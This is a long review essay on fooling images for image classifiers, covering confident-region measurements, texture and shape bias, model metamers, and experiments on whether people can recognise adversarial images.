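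The 18 CIFAR-10 networks differed in robust accuracy, the share of test photographs that they still label correctly under attack. Networks with higher robust accuracy tended to have lower participation ratios, and recognisable samples appeared only where the ratio was low. In a network with a robust accuracy of 71%, some samples for "horse", "dog" and "deer" looked like those animals, and the ratios for these classes were 140, 133 and 80. In a network with a robust accuracy of 43%, the ratios ranged from 1,397 to 3,016 and the samples were unrecognisable.

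### What the ratio measures

Strictly speaking, all these regions have the same dimension. If a network gives an image a confidence of 95%, any small enough change to the image leaves the confidence above 90%, because confidence changes continuously with the pixels. The region therefore extends at least a little way in all 3,072 directions. This is true of every continuous classifier, including a robust or perfect one. The participation ratio instead measures how evenly a collection of samples is spread over those directions. The paper's appendices compare the theory with earlier accounts of adversarial perturbations but do not address this point.

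The spread of the samples also depends on where the search began. Uniform static varies equally in every direction, so its true participation ratio is 3,072. An estimate from N samples comes out slightly lower, at about

$$\frac{D}{1 + D/N}$$

for D-dimensional noise. Salvatore and colleagues used up to a million samples per class on CIFAR-10, and for D = 3,072 and N = 1,000,000 the formula gives 3,063. That is practically the figure they report for the standard network. Their samples could be spread this way because the search hardly moved the static. They found that the squared distance between the start and the end of the search falls towards zero for the networks with the highest ratios, whereas two random static images are 512 apart on average. An appendix also reports that the samples from standard networks have the flat frequency spectrum of white noise, which is what nearly unaltered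 static would have.

The figure of 3,060 is therefore mostly a property of the static, and it can't show that the region fills image space. A region can take up almost none of the space and still be only a small change away from nearly every image in it. Suppose a classifier compares an image with one faint pattern, spread evenly over all 3,072 pixel values, and gives a confident label whenever the match is at least 1.5 units above the average for static. Static varies by only about 0.29 units (one standard deviation) along any such pattern, so only about one static image in ten million gets a confident label. But a search can move any of the others into the region by changing each pixel value by about 7/255, a squared distance of only about 2.25. The samples would still have a true participation ratio of 3,071.

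This fits the evidence that ordinary classifiers trained on ImageNet label most static with only modest confidence, and that a search easily raises it. Salvatore and colleagues do not report how much of the static was already above the threshold before the search, which would directly measure a region's share of the space. The objection does not affect their finding that close to almost any static image are others that a standard network will confidently call a cat or a truck.

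Restarting the search from photographs would show how much the participation ratio depends on starting from static. One appendix does this for the class "truck" and finds that photographs of other things are slightly closer to the region than static is, but it gives only distances, not participation ratios. The search would barely move the photographs either, so the samples for a standard network would presumably vary about as much as photographs do, and the ratio for the same region would be closer to 10 than to 3,060.

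### Robust networks and human recognition

The low ratios of robust networks are harder to attribute to the starting static. The searches on all 18 networks began with the same kind of static, so if the static alone determined the result, every ratio would have been about 3,060. For the most robust networks, the search had to move the image a squared distance of about 600, which is more than separates two random static images. This replaced most of the static with patterns that came from the network, and these varied in far fewer ways. Some of the patterns look like horses and deer, which is further evidence that the regions really differ.

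The size of the difference is less certain. Robust networks usually give correctly labelled test photographs a confidence of only 60% to 70%, while standard networks often give 95% or more. A threshold of 0.9 is therefore routine for a standard network but extreme for a robust one, and the search has to go further to reach it on the robust network. A threshold set relative to each network's usual confidence would be fairer. The link between distance and participation ratio, which Salvatore and colleagues present as a second successful prediction, is also not independent of the first. A search that moves the static only a little must leave its spread almost intact, so a short distance necessarily comes with a high ratio.

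Salvatore and colleagues' comparison with people is also incomplete because it represents the human idea of a cat by photographs of cats. People recognise drawings of cats, cats in odd colours, and cat photographs with faint noise as well. Because small changes to an image in any direction leave a cat recognisable, the full set of images that people would call cats has 3,072 dimensions too.

How much this matters depends on the measure. Suppose photographs of a class have a pixel variance of 0.06 and a participation ratio of 10. Adding noise with a standard deviation of 8/255 raises the ratio only to about 10.3, because the noise adds very little variance in any one direction. Blending each photograph half and half with static raises it to about 56. So even a generous allowance for what people can recognise through noise leaves a wide gap between 56 and 3,060. But a fair comparison would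 put people through the same procedure, starting with static and changing it as little as possible until they see a cat. People would surely need a much larger change than a standard network does. That would support Salvatore and colleagues' main point, that the network's regions come much closer to arbitrary images than ours do, without relying on any claim about dimension.

### Cutting through the regions instead

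In earlier work, *What does a deep neural network confidently perceive?*, Fort, Cubuk and colleagues (2022) avoided the dependence on static by searching for confident images inside random slices of image space. They used the fact that two flat shapes in a space of D dimensions normally meet if their dimensions add up to at least D. In a three-dimensional room, for example, a random line will normally hit an infinite flat sheet but miss another line. So if a random slice needs d dimensions before it reliably meets a region of confident images, that region behaves like a flat shape of dimension D − d.

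For each test, Fort and colleagues took a training photograph from outside the target class, picked d random directions, and let gradient descent change the photograph only along those directions. They recorded the d at which the search typically reached 50% confidence in the target class. For a well-trained CIFAR-10 network, this d was under 72 for every class, which gives each class's region an effective dimension of more than 3,000 out of 3,072.

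This differs from the strict dimension because it depends on how wide the region looks from the starting point, so a tiny blob would score low even though it extends in every direction. The starting points were photographs, so static can't have produced the result. Fort and colleagues' figure is therefore better evidence than the participation ratio that a search can reach confident regions from almost anywhere.

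Fort and colleagues give a participation ratio of 260 for the photographs in a CIFAR-10 class, while the 2026 paper, which has two of the same authors, gives about 10. If 260 were right, the most robust networks would already match photographs on this measure. But Fort and colleagues also report that about 98 directions account for 90% of the variance. The participation ratio then can't exceed 98/0.9², or about 121, so the lower figure is more plausible.

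The two papers' results also conflict on what a large region means. In the 2026 study, the networks that best withstood attacks had the lowest ratios. In Fort and colleagues' experiments, the effective dimension rose with the size of the training set and the width of the network, and networks with larger regions were more robust to noise and other corruptions. Networks that had memorised randomly shuffled labels, and so could not generalise, had smaller regions than those trained on the real labels. Averaging several networks was the only change that both improved accuracy and shrank the regions, presumably because all of the networks then have to give an image a high score.

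The findings can both be true, because withstanding random corruption is different from withstanding an attack, the papers measure size differently, and Fort and colleagues' networks lacked the adversarial training that most robust networks get. But the network with shuffled labels did not have the largest confident regions, as it should have if large regions were in themselves a sign that a network had failed to learn its classes.

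## Do the labels show that networks have not learned the structure of objects?

Many of the images that Nguyen and colleagues evolved with CPPN encoding repeat a single pattern, such as the button of a remote control. CPPNs tend to produce regular images, so the repetition might have had nothing to do with the network's score. To check, the researchers removed some of the copies by hand and ran the edited images through the network again. In many cases its confidence fell slightly, so the extra copies had been raising it.

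This result is the main support for step 2 of the inference, the claim that the network does not use object structure to recognise a class. Nguyen and colleagues argue that if the network had learned how a fox's parts are arranged, many pairs of ears should have lowered its confidence. Instead, repetition raised it.

The copies may have mattered a lot even though the drop in confidence was small. Suppose each ear adds 1.5 to the logit of a fox class and the other 999 classes have logits of 0. Ten ears give a logit of 15 and a confidence of 99.97%. Removing two of them cuts the logit by a fifth, to 12, but confidence falls only to 99.4%.

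A more serious limitation is that the researchers changed the number of copies but not their arrangement. The test shows that evidence from separate parts adds up, but it can't show whether the same parts would have scored higher in the right places. To find out, researchers would have to keep the parts and move them, or build a network that cannot use their positions.

### Recognition from small patches

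Brendel and Bethge (2019), in *Approximating CNNs with Bag-of-local-Features models works surprisingly well on ImageNet*, built such a network by modifying ResNet-50. Their BagNet computes features for each small patch of the image separately, turns them into a score for every class, and averages the scores over all N patches:

$$z_c = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} w_c \cdot \varphi(\text{patch}_i)$$

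Here φ gives the features of a patch and w_c holds the weights for class c. An average does not depend on order, so rearranging the patches would not change the logit z_c.

With patches of 33 by 33 pixels, each about 2% of the picture, the network's top five labels included the correct one for 87.6% of ImageNet test photographs. With patches of 17 by 17 pixels, they included it for 80.5%, about the same as AlexNet. Small patches can identify a class in unexpected ways. For example, the BagNets often recognised the tench, a large fish, by fingers against a greenish background, because people tend to hold a tench up for the camera.

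Brendel and Bethge point out that for a BagNet, a picture of five unconnected wheels is stronger evidence of a bicycle than a photograph of a bicycle. Nguyen and colleagues found the same pattern with repeated parts. But a BagNet is built to work this way, and its accuracy shows only that ImageNet can largely be solved without using the arrangement of parts. Brendel and Bethge tested in two ways whether ordinary networks also solve it like this.

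First, they scrambled photographs with a texture-synthesis algorithm that roughly preserves an image's local features but not their positions. VGG16's accuracy fell only from 90.1% to 79.4%, although people find many of the scrambled pictures very hard to recognise. The algorithm does not work with ResNets, so this result covers only one older design.

The second test measured interactions between distant parts of an image. If covering one wheel lowers the "bicycle" logit by 2 and covering the other lowers it by 3, covering both should lower it by 5 in a network that just adds up local evidence. In a network that uses the wheels' relative positions, the joint effect should differ from the sum. VGG16 showed few interactions between parts more than 30 pixels apart. Deeper and more accurate networks showed more, so they combine information over larger distances. That information could be about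 object structure or about larger stretches of texture.

### Texture against shape

A more direct test uses cue-conflict images, in which the outline belongs to one class and the surface texture to another, such as a cat with an elephant's skin. Geirhos and colleagues introduced the test for ImageNet networks in 2019. *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust, shape-based AI vision* (2025) describes their measure, shape bias, as the number of images a network labels by shape divided by the number it labels by either shape or texture. According to *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (2025), standard networks such as ResNet-50 typically choose the texture 70% to 80% of the time.

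This measure leaves out every image that the network labels by neither shape nor texture, which makes the score hard to interpret. Suppose a network labels 100 of 1,000 cue-conflict images by shape, 300 by texture and 600 by neither. Its shape bias is 100 out of 400, or 25%. If a change to the network or the images reduces the texture labels to 100, the shape bias doubles to 50%, although the network recognises no more shapes than before.

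*Visual Anagrams* describes an experiment that removed the texture from the background of cue-conflict images and left the shapes intact. This raised ordinary networks' shape-bias scores about as much as training on stylised photographs does, where the altered textures no longer predict the class. A higher score may therefore mean only that texture has less influence.

*On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* (2026) found that the original cue-conflict images are also ambiguous to people. Agreement on their textures had a kappa of only 0.29, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. On a new set of images, with kappas of 0.98 for shape and 0.80 for texture, convolutional networks trained on ImageNet averaged 46% accuracy on the shape cues and 63% on the texture cues. So these networks do better with texture, but they can also recognise many objects by shape.

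Researchers still disagree about whether these networks are biased towards texture. *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* (2025) rejects the 2019 conclusion that they are, based on experiments that suppress features in a controlled way. In *The Shape of Events* (2026), however, the standard network still decided mainly by texture. Versions trained to favour edges moved most of the way to human levels of shape bias, and their accuracy fell more sharply than the standard network's when the researchers cut photographs into a grid and shuffled the pieces. The paper cautions that a preference in cue-conflict images does not by itself show what a network relies on.

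These measurements mostly concern networks trained on ImageNet, so they don't settle how much the largest current models use shape. *Adopting a human developmental visual diet* reports that networks become shape-based when their training imitates how human vision develops. If so, the preference for texture comes at least partly from training and is not built into this kind of network.

### Confident labels from a few pixels

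Carter, Jain and colleagues (2020), in *Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies*, asked how little of a real photograph a network needs. They looked for a small set of pixels S that is enough on its own to keep the confidence in the network's label above a threshold τ:

$$f_c(x_S) \ge \tau$$

Here f_c is the network's confidence in class c, and x_S is the photograph with every pixel outside S replaced by the average value. The search starts with the whole photograph and repeatedly masks the pixel whose removal lowers the confidence least.

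Three kinds of network trained on CIFAR-10 reached 99% confidence from, on average, fewer than 5% (about 51) of an image's 1,024 pixels. The table compares the accuracy of one of these networks, ResNet18, with that of people.

| Pixels shown | ResNet18 | People |
|---|---|---|
| All | 95.2% | about 94% |
| The 5% chosen by the search | 94.8% | 19.2% |
| A random 5% | 10.1% | not tested |

Guessing would give 10%. The human figure for the chosen pixels comes from only four people, who each labelled 100 images, but the gap is too large for the small sample to matter. On ImageNet, the network Inception v3 needed an average of 9% of a photograph's pixels to reach 90% confidence, and those pixels were often outside the object. In one photograph of a pizza, they were mainly on the plate and the table.

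These results show that a network can confidently label an image with no visible object, even when all the unmasked pixels come from a real photograph of the class. They are weaker evidence about how the network labels the complete photograph. A few coloured specks on a plain background are unlike the network's training images, and a search chose them for their score, as in the searches for pixels that fool a network when added to a black image. The chosen pixels are enough for a confident label when the rest are masked, but other pixels may contribute as much or more in the complete photograph.

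The chosen pixels were also specific to one network. The ResNet18 used to choose them labelled 94.8% of the resulting images correctly, but a second ResNet18, which differed only in its random starting weights, labelled just 25.8% correctly. Yet when Carter and colleagues trained new networks only on such images, the networks reached about 95% accuracy on new images made in the same way. They conclude that the pixels carry real statistical patterns of the classes. The selection itself may instead reveal the label, because the search chose pixels to support the class that the first network had predicted. Training a network on the positions of the pixels without their colours would show how much this matters.

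### Features that suffice and features that are absent

All this evidence shows that local features can be enough for a label. Step 2 makes the stronger claim that the network does not use structure, and the claim about representation also requires structure to be absent from the network's internal activity.

The difference is easy to see in a toy network with 1,000 classes. Let T be 1 if an image has the texture of a starfish and 0 otherwise, and let S be 1 if it has five arms around a centre. Suppose the logit for "starfish" is

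$$z = 12\,T + 12\,S$$

and all other logits are 0. A patch of starfish texture with no arms gets a logit of 12 and a confidence of 99.4%, so it fools the network. But a line drawing of a starfish, with the arms and no texture, also gets 99.4%. This network has learned the structure of a starfish and can recognise one by structure alone.

If the second weight is instead zero, so that z = 12T, the texture patch still gets 99.4%, but the drawing gets 0.1%. The two networks give the fooling image the same score and differ only on the drawing. Even the second network might compute S in an earlier layer and give it no weight in the last one. It would then represent structure, but that structure would not affect the label.

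The argument from repeated parts holds only if a network that had learned structure would lower its score for images that lack it. Training does little to produce this behaviour, because it would help only if some training photographs showed many fox ears and had a label other than "fox", and such photographs hardly exist. A network could learn exactly how a fox's ears are arranged, use this to recognise foxes, and still give a high "fox" score to an image full of ears.

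### Searching among more natural images

Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune themselves went on to publish some of the best-known evidence against their 2014 suggestion. Yosinski, Clune and colleagues (2015), in *Understanding Neural Networks Through Deep Visualization*, used gradient ascent on a network almost identical to AlexNet, but corrected the image after each step:

$$x \leftarrow r\!\left(x + \eta \, \frac{\partial a}{\partial x}\right)$$

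Here a is the score they wanted to raise, η is the step size, and r is a correction that makes the image slightly more natural. They combined up to four corrections. Two were the shrinking and blurring already used in 2014, and the other two blanked out pixels that were faint or contributed little to the score.

Yosinski and colleagues tried 300 random combinations of settings and chose four that gave clear pictures. They report that a viewer can guess the class from a set of these pictures in nearly every case. Some of the beetles pictured had a coherent structure more than 100 pixels across, in images 227 pixels wide. They concluded that the constraints in earlier searches may have been too weak, and that the network's weights encode a jaguar's spots and "to some extent also its four legs".

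They also found a unit in the fifth layer that responded to the faces of people, cats and lions at different sizes and angles, although ImageNet has no class for faces. This is evidence that a network can represent things it has no label for.

Nguyen, Dosovitskiy and colleagues (2016), in *Synthesizing the preferred inputs for neurons in neural networks*, used a much stronger constraint. They took a second network, called a generator, which two of them had trained earlier to turn a list of numbers into a realistic picture. Instead of changing pixels, they searched for the list y whose picture G(y) scored highest:

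$$\hat{y} = \arg\max_y \big( \Phi_h(G(y)) - \lambda \lVert y \rVert \big)$$

Φ_h is the score of the chosen class or unit, and the second term discourages extreme values in the list. Many of the resulting pictures looked almost real and showed whole objects, such as a table lamp with a base and shade. According to the paper, this contradicts the earlier hypothesis that networks often ignore an object's global structure.

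Some classes still produced blobs of texture, but this may reflect the training photographs. Only 2% of those for "school bus" showed the whole bus in a standard view. When the researchers moved the standard views of five such objects into separate classes and trained a new network, the search produced whole objects for these classes.

The results extend to CLIP. *Direct Ascent Synthesis* compares three versions of the same kind of search. Changing pixels directly gave noise-like patterns. Adding small random shifts and noise, and using several CLIP models at once, gave some structure but no coherent picture. When the picture was also built from layers at many resolutions, the search gave recognisable scenes. The method also recovered the general layout of a photograph of 150,528 numbers from CLIP's 512-number summary of it.

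### How much structure does the constraint supply?

A constrained search can find a well-formed object even if the network has learned nothing about structure. If the search were restricted to actual photographs, a network that recognises starfish purely by texture would give its highest score to a photograph with a lot of starfish texture, and that photograph would presumably show a starfish with its arms in the right places. The structure would come entirely from the restriction. Searching the images of a generator that produces mostly realistic objects is close to this case.

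The results suggest that the generator supplied much of the structure in the 2016 pictures. Its list of numbers represented the activity in one layer of a network. Generators built for earlier layers typically produced pictures made of repeated fragments, much like those of 2014, while one built for a later layer produced pictures with a much more coherent structure, even though the same network scored the pictures each time. The researchers also found no correlation between how strongly a picture activated a unit and how recognisable it was.

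To test whether the structure came only from the generator, Nguyen and colleagues trained a network on 2,000 classes. Half were the normal ImageNet classes, and half contained the same kinds of photographs cut into quarters and reassembled in random order. With the same generator, the search produced coherent objects for many of the normal classes and cut-up objects for the scrambled ones. This shows that the generator does not turn everything into a whole object, and that what the network has learned affects the structure of the picture.

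This result doesn't show that an ordinary ImageNet network has learned structure, because this network was trained on a task that ordinary networks aren't, telling a fox from a cut-up fox. The two differ only in the arrangement of the quarters and the seams between them. A better control would be to run the search on a BagNet, which cannot use any arrangement larger than a patch. If the search still produced whole foxes, their arrangement would have to come from the generator.

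Blurring and shrinking contain no information about beetles or jaguars, so the 2015 pictures are better evidence that the network supplied the structure, even though they are less realistic. The layers in *Direct Ascent Synthesis* likewise contain no information about particular objects, though they favour smooth, large-scale patterns. However, the people who judged these pictures knew what they were meant to show, and Yosinski and colleagues selected the clearest ones for most classes. *Direct Ascent Synthesis* also had to steer many searches away from the caption "multiple exposure" to prevent stacked images. Its results concern CLIP, which learns from captions and may need to represent more of a scene than an ImageNet classifier does.

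The constrained searches therefore make it implausible that these networks contain no information about structure, but they can't show how much the networks contain. Testing this without such a constraint requires examining the network's internal activity directly.

### Images that match a network's internal activity

A fooling image shares only a label with real photographs of the class. Its representation may be quite different from theirs. Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023), in *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, made images that share the representation too. They recorded the activity A that a photograph produced at one stage of a network. Then they started from noise and changed it step by step so that its own activity A′ approached A, by minimising

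$$\frac{\lVert A - A' \rVert}{\lVert A \rVert}$$

The result is a model metamer, an image that looks different from the photograph but has nearly the same representation. Later layers receive only the output of earlier ones, so their activity nearly matches too. Feather and colleagues kept a metamer only if the network gave it the same label as the photograph and its activity matched the photograph's far more closely than randomly paired images matched each other.

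They made metamers of 400 photographs for each stage they tested, and had roughly 20 people per experiment sort them into 16 categories such as "bear" and "chair". Five of the networks were trained on ImageNet, and five more on larger collections. People recognised nearly 90% of the original photographs. They also recognised metamers from early stages well, but their accuracy fell at later stages and was close to guessing (about 6%) at the last. Many late-stage metamers looked like noise.

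ResNet-50 reduces 150,528 pixel values to a final representation of 2,048 numbers, so a great many images must share each representation. Human vision presumably discards information too, but these networks differ from it in which images they represent alike. They give a photograph of a bear nearly the same representation as an image in which people can find no bear.

Metamers are stronger evidence than a confident label, because neither a new last layer nor a detector such as OpenMax, which works on the logits, could fix the problem. Either would receive almost the same numbers for the metamer as for the photograph.

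But the metamers do not support the idea that networks fail because they use texture instead of shape. Feather and colleagues tested two networks trained on stylised photographs, which make a network rely less on texture. People found their metamers just as hard to recognise as those of the standard versions. The noise-like metamers also contain no fur or feathers that people can see, yet the cue-conflict tests show that networks have learned texture. A network can therefore have learned a feature that people cannot see in an unrecognisable image, so the static that the 2014 network labelled "lion" does not prove that the network had not learned the structure of a lion.

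Much of what makes a metamer recognisable to a network is specific to that network. Other networks generally failed to recognise late-stage metamers made for a standard ResNet-50. If networks recognised metamers only because they all ignore structure and respond to the same local features, the other networks should often have recognised the ResNet-50's metamers too.

Adversarial training, in which a network learns from perturbed images, made metamers considerably easier for people to recognise, though still harder than photographs. Adding a smoothness constraint to the search also helped, but less. Feather and colleagues argue that such constraints defeat the purpose of the test, because they hide how much the network's criteria for recognising images differ from ours. On this view, metamers reflect the network alone, unlike the attractive pictures of 2015 and 2016, which also reflect the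 constraints used to make them.

A network's resistance to fooling images was a poor guide to how recognisable its metamers were. Feather and colleagues compared two altered versions of AlexNet. One reduced the distortions that arise when a network shrinks an image, and the other began with fixed filters modelled on the visual cortex. Both were harder to fool than the standard network, and they withstood adversarial perturbations about equally well. But the first had much more recognisable metamers than the second, mainly at the middle stages.

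Metamers restore part of the original claim. They show that an image can produce the same activity in a network's late layers as a bear does without having the structure of a bear, or even any visible part of one. Those layers may still carry information about structure. Suppose a unit responds strongly to photographs of bears and weakly to the same photographs with the head, legs and body rearranged. Its activity then carries some information about how the parts are arranged, at least for photographs. A search could still find noise that activates the unit just as strongly, because small changes to thousands of pixels can add up to a large effect.

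Researchers could easily look for such information by taking an ordinary ImageNet network, freezing all its weights, and training only a new last layer to tell intact photographs from rearranged ones, with the seams disguised. If this layer succeeded on new photographs, the network would already have represented arrangement before the layer was trained, even if it confidently labels many fooling images.

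## Do people see in these images what the networks see?

Nguyen and colleagues called their fooling images "totally unrecognizable to human eyes", but they did not test this on anyone. Elsewhere they conceded that many of the labels for CPPN images make sense in hindsight, though only some of the labels for static do. The first step of the argument about object structure depends on people not recognising the images.

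### Guessing the network's label

Zhou and Firestone (2019) tested the claim in eight online experiments, reported in *Humans can decipher adversarial images*. Five used images from the 2014 study, and the other three used altered digits, photographs and 3D objects. They analysed answers from 161 to 185 people in each of the five. In most of these, they told participants that a machine had labelled the pictures, sometimes in surprising ways, and asked them to guess the machine's labels.

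The first experiment used 48 CPPN images that fool AlexNet. Each image appeared with two labels, AlexNet's label for it and one taken at random from the other 47 images. People picked AlexNet's label 74% of the time, compared with 50% expected from guessing, and they preferred it for 45 of the 48 images.

A random label can be easy to reject on colour alone, as an orange-yellow blob looks more like a bagel than a pinwheel. The second experiment therefore paired the network's first choice with its second, such as "bagel" with "pretzel", and people still preferred the first choice for 71% of the images. In the third experiment, people could choose from all 48 labels. The network's label was among their five most popular answers for 63% of the images, compared with about 10% if they had answered at random.

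*Are Deep Neural Networks Adequate Behavioural Models of Human Visual Perception?* (2023), a review, objects that anticipating a network's label is "very different from being susceptible" to the image. One version of the 48-label experiment partly answers this objection. People were asked "What is this?" without being told to guess a machine's answer, and their agreement with the network barely changed. But they had to choose from labels the network had given to images in the set, so they couldn't answer that they saw only a pattern of lines.

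To test static, Zhou and Firestone showed people eight images at once, all made with direct encoding. On each trial, people saw a label such as "robin" with five photographs of robins, and picked the static image that matched it best. Guessing would be right one time in eight. 81% of participants did better than that, and the group as a whole did better on every image. Zhou and Firestone mention that a very close look may reveal a small "object" in each image, often near the centre, so the static wasn't entirely featureless.

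People also got better over the eight trials, which Zhou and Firestone take as a sign that practice helps. Elimination could also explain this, because someone who matches the first few images correctly and doesn't choose them again has fewer left to choose from.

### Looking like a bagel without looking to be one

Zhou and Firestone conclude that human intuition is "a more reliable guide" to networks' mistakes than researchers had assumed, and that people and networks use, or can use, some of the same image features. In a 2018 preprint, they had written "far more reliable". They do not claim that people recognise the objects, and they doubt that anyone could easily name the classes without some idea of the options.

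Their explanation is that people distinguish between looking like something and looking to *be* that thing. A cloud can look like a dog without anyone taking it for one. A classifier that must choose from a fixed list of labels cannot express this difference. On this view, the golden blob does look more like a bagel than a baseball, so both the network and the participants choose "bagel" when they have to pick a label.

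This explains the choice of label better than it explains the confidence. Zhou and Firestone suggest that softmax could produce high confidence from human answers too, if one treated the number of votes for each answer as its score. Suppose that 48 of 167 people choose the matching static image, which is about the average rate, and 17 choose each of the other seven. Softmax applied to the vote counts gives the matching image practically 100%, because it leads by 31 votes. Softmax gives it only 15% when applied to the shares of the vote, 0.29 and 0.10, so the result depends on an arbitrary choice of units. The scale of a network's logits is not arbitrary in this way, because training adjusts it on labelled photographs.

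### Two ways to score agreement

*Humans can decipher adversarial images* mostly reports how many people, and how many images, showed above-chance agreement with the network. Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020), in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, used the same data to calculate average agreement. The table compares the two measures, in per cent.

| Task | Expected from guessing | Average agreement | People above chance | Images above chance |
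|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network's label or a random one | 50 | 74.2 | 98 | 94 |
| Network's first or second choice | 50 | 61.6 | 91 | 71 |
| 48 labels, guess the machine's answer | 2.1 | 10.1 | 88 | 79 |
| 48 labels, "What is this?" | 2.1 | 10.0 | 90 | 81 |
| Match static to a label | 12.5 | 29.0 | 81 | 100 |

The scores differ most when there are 48 labels. Someone who guesses on all 48 images should match the network once on average, so Zhou and Firestone counted everyone with two or more matches as above chance, plus half of those with exactly one. Dujmović and colleagues worked out how a group of blindfolded participants would do. The probability of k matches is

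$$P(k) = \binom{48}{k}\left(\frac{1}{48}\right)^{k}\left(\frac{47}{48}\right)^{48-k}$$

This gives 37.2% for exactly one match and 26.4% for two or more. The rule would count 26.4% plus half of 37.2%, or about 45%, of the blindfolded participants as agreeing with the network. The real figures of 88% and 90% are far higher, so the agreement is not due to chance. But none of the 335 participants in the two 48-label experiments matched the network on even half of the images, so the high figures don't mean that people usually gave its answer.

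A blog post, *An Adversarial (re)Analysis of Zhou/Firestone 2019* (2019), had already tried a stricter count on the first experiment. It counted a person as above chance only if the 95% confidence interval for their agreement was entirely above 50%, which requires at least 32 matches out of 48. By this standard, 81.2% of people and 85.4% of images were above chance. The images had been selected for AlexNet's confidence, but the post mistakenly suggests that PicBreeder users had bred them for their looks, which would make the agreement unsurprising.

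The same ability can produce both 74% agreement with the network when people choose between two labels and 10% when they choose among 48. Suppose that for half of the images people can narrow the 48 labels down to six, including the network's, and that for the other half they can only guess. They would then choose the network's label over a random one about 72% of the time and pick it from the full list about 9% of the time, close to the real results. People also preferred the network's first choice to its second 61.6% of the time, which suggests that they can make some finer distinctions.

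Agreement also varied widely between images. In the 48-label experiments, Dujmović and colleagues found that agreement was at or below chance for 21 images. They presumably used a statistical test, since some of these images were numerically above chance. On average, the network's label ranked ninth or tenth among people's answers. Agreement was much higher for a few images, such as the "chainlink fence", which looked like a chain-link fence. Others had features that fit several classes, such as the repeated rectangles of the "computer keyboard". Dujmović and colleagues conclude that people were mostly making educated guesses from such features.

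Firestone reviewed Dujmović and colleagues' paper for *eLife*, which published the reviewers' comments. To defend his scoring, he argued that if someone calls a diet totally ineffective, it is a good reply to show that 95% of dieters lost some weight, even if most lost little. His experiments, he said, were likewise a reply to the words "totally unrecognizable". He added that Nguyen had written to him and Zhou to say that the phrase "might have been an overstatement".

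The two groups therefore disagree less than their papers' titles suggest, especially the title of the critique's earlier conference version, *Humans cannot decipher adversarial images*. Many of the CPPN images contain something that people can connect with the label. This refutes the absolute claim, but it does not show that people and networks classify these images in the same way.

### Harder choices and different images

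Dujmović and colleagues then ran five experiments of their own, each with about 200 people. The first tested whether agreement depended on the other labels people could choose from. It used ten of the 48 CPPN images, with four labels for each. One group saw the network's label with three random ones. The other group saw it with three labels that the researchers had chosen because the objects they named shared a visible feature with the image. For a glowing orange curve that the network labelled "volcano", these were "lighter", "missile" and "table lamp".

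People agreed with the network 49.8% of the time when the alternative labels were random, and 28.5% when they were competing ones. Guessing would give 25%. The researchers chose the competing labels by eye to make the task hard, but people would surely still have picked the right label for a photograph of a volcano. The network had given "volcano" more than 99%, so its confidence in the three competing labels combined was below 1%. People could see that the image belonged with a group of glowing, curved things, but couldn't tell which one it was.

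The second experiment kept the classes and changed the images. Nguyen and colleagues had produced five images for each class, and 100 people picked the ones that looked most and least like it. Other participants then chose between the network's label and three random ones. They agreed with the network well above the 25% expected by chance for the best images, but significantly below it for the worst, where they tended to reject its label. The low agreement is partly a result of the selection, since people had chosen those images for looking least like their class. The network was equally confident in both sets, which is more telling.

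The third compared the four kinds of image evolved in 2014, and people chose from ten labels for each image. They chose the network's label about 26% of the time for images made to fool the ImageNet network, but near the 10% expected from guessing for the MNIST network's images. Within the MNIST set, they did slightly better than chance with CPPN images, but not with directly encoded static.

For their fourth experiment, Dujmović and colleagues made new static-like images for two ImageNet networks, AlexNet and ResNet-18. Starting from random pixels, they used gradient ascent until the network was more than 99% confident in a chosen class. People saw three of these images beside five photographs of a class and picked the one they thought contained an object of that class. They did no better than chance for either network, and no individual image was picked correctly at a rate significantly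 above chance.

Reviewers of the paper had asked whether networks agree with one another on fooling images. If two copies of AlexNet disagreed, disagreement between AlexNet and people would mean little. The fifth experiment therefore used 20 evolved images that at least nine out of ten networks labelled the same way, with a median confidence of about 93%. People agreed with the networks more often than chance when the alternative labels were random, but slightly less often than chance when the alternatives were competing labels.

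Two choices made low agreement more likely in this last experiment. The first author had removed images that looked like the class, and the competing labels drew on names that 20 other people had suggested for the images. It is therefore not surprising that agreement fell below chance. The result still shows that people often see something in these images that differs from the networks' label, even when nearly all the networks agree.

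### Can people perceive more than they report?

People may perceive things they can't put into words. Lepori and Firestone (2020), in *Can you hear me now?*, argue that asking people to describe a stimulus underestimates what they perceive, and that comparisons with machines need more sensitive tests, such as a choice between two answers. They demonstrated this with sound. Earlier researchers had distorted spoken commands so that a speech recogniser still recognised them, and reported that no listener could write down the words.

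Lepori and Firestone made similar clips and gave people easier tasks. Listeners could tell a clip from the same clip played backwards 70.6% of the time. They picked the right word to finish a familiar phrase 67.6% of the time, and the right answer to a spoken sum, such as "six minus two", 64.6% of the time. Guessing would give 50% in each case. People who heard only "plus" or "minus" in a sum could have improved their chances by picking the larger answer after "plus" and the smaller one after "minus", but they did just as well on sums where that strategy would have given the wrong answer.

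These results support the use of forced choices and explain how an image that nobody could name might still carry information that people can use. But the clips were made from real speech, so they already contained the words, whereas a search that starts from random pixels need not add any features of a robin to the image. In Dujmović and colleagues' forced-choice test with new static, people scored at chance even with photographs of the class to help them. Many of Feather and colleagues' metamers also remained unrecognisable when people had only 16 categories to choose from.

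Sensitive tests can also reveal differences between people and networks. Lepori and Firestone note that if people consistently preferred "chainlink fence" for the image that a network labels "baseball", this would be stronger evidence that people and the network represent the image differently. The experiments with competing labels are close to such a test, and for several kinds of image people did not favour the network's label.

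### Is it only a matter of eyesight?

Zhou and Firestone offer another explanation for why people can't decipher some images. A network receives exact pixel values, while people see a screen through eyes with limited resolution and sensitivity to contrast. Some adversarial perturbations are too small to change what a monitor displays. When people fail to notice these changes, we may learn nothing about how people classify objects.

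Dujmović and colleagues give two reasons why human eyesight cannot be the main explanation. First, the same evolutionary method produced some images that people could match to the label and others that they could not, and the researchers see no reason why the network should have relied on features invisible to people only in the second group. Second, networks also make mistakes when a picture's colours are changed or an object is turned to an unusual angle, and people can easily see these changes.

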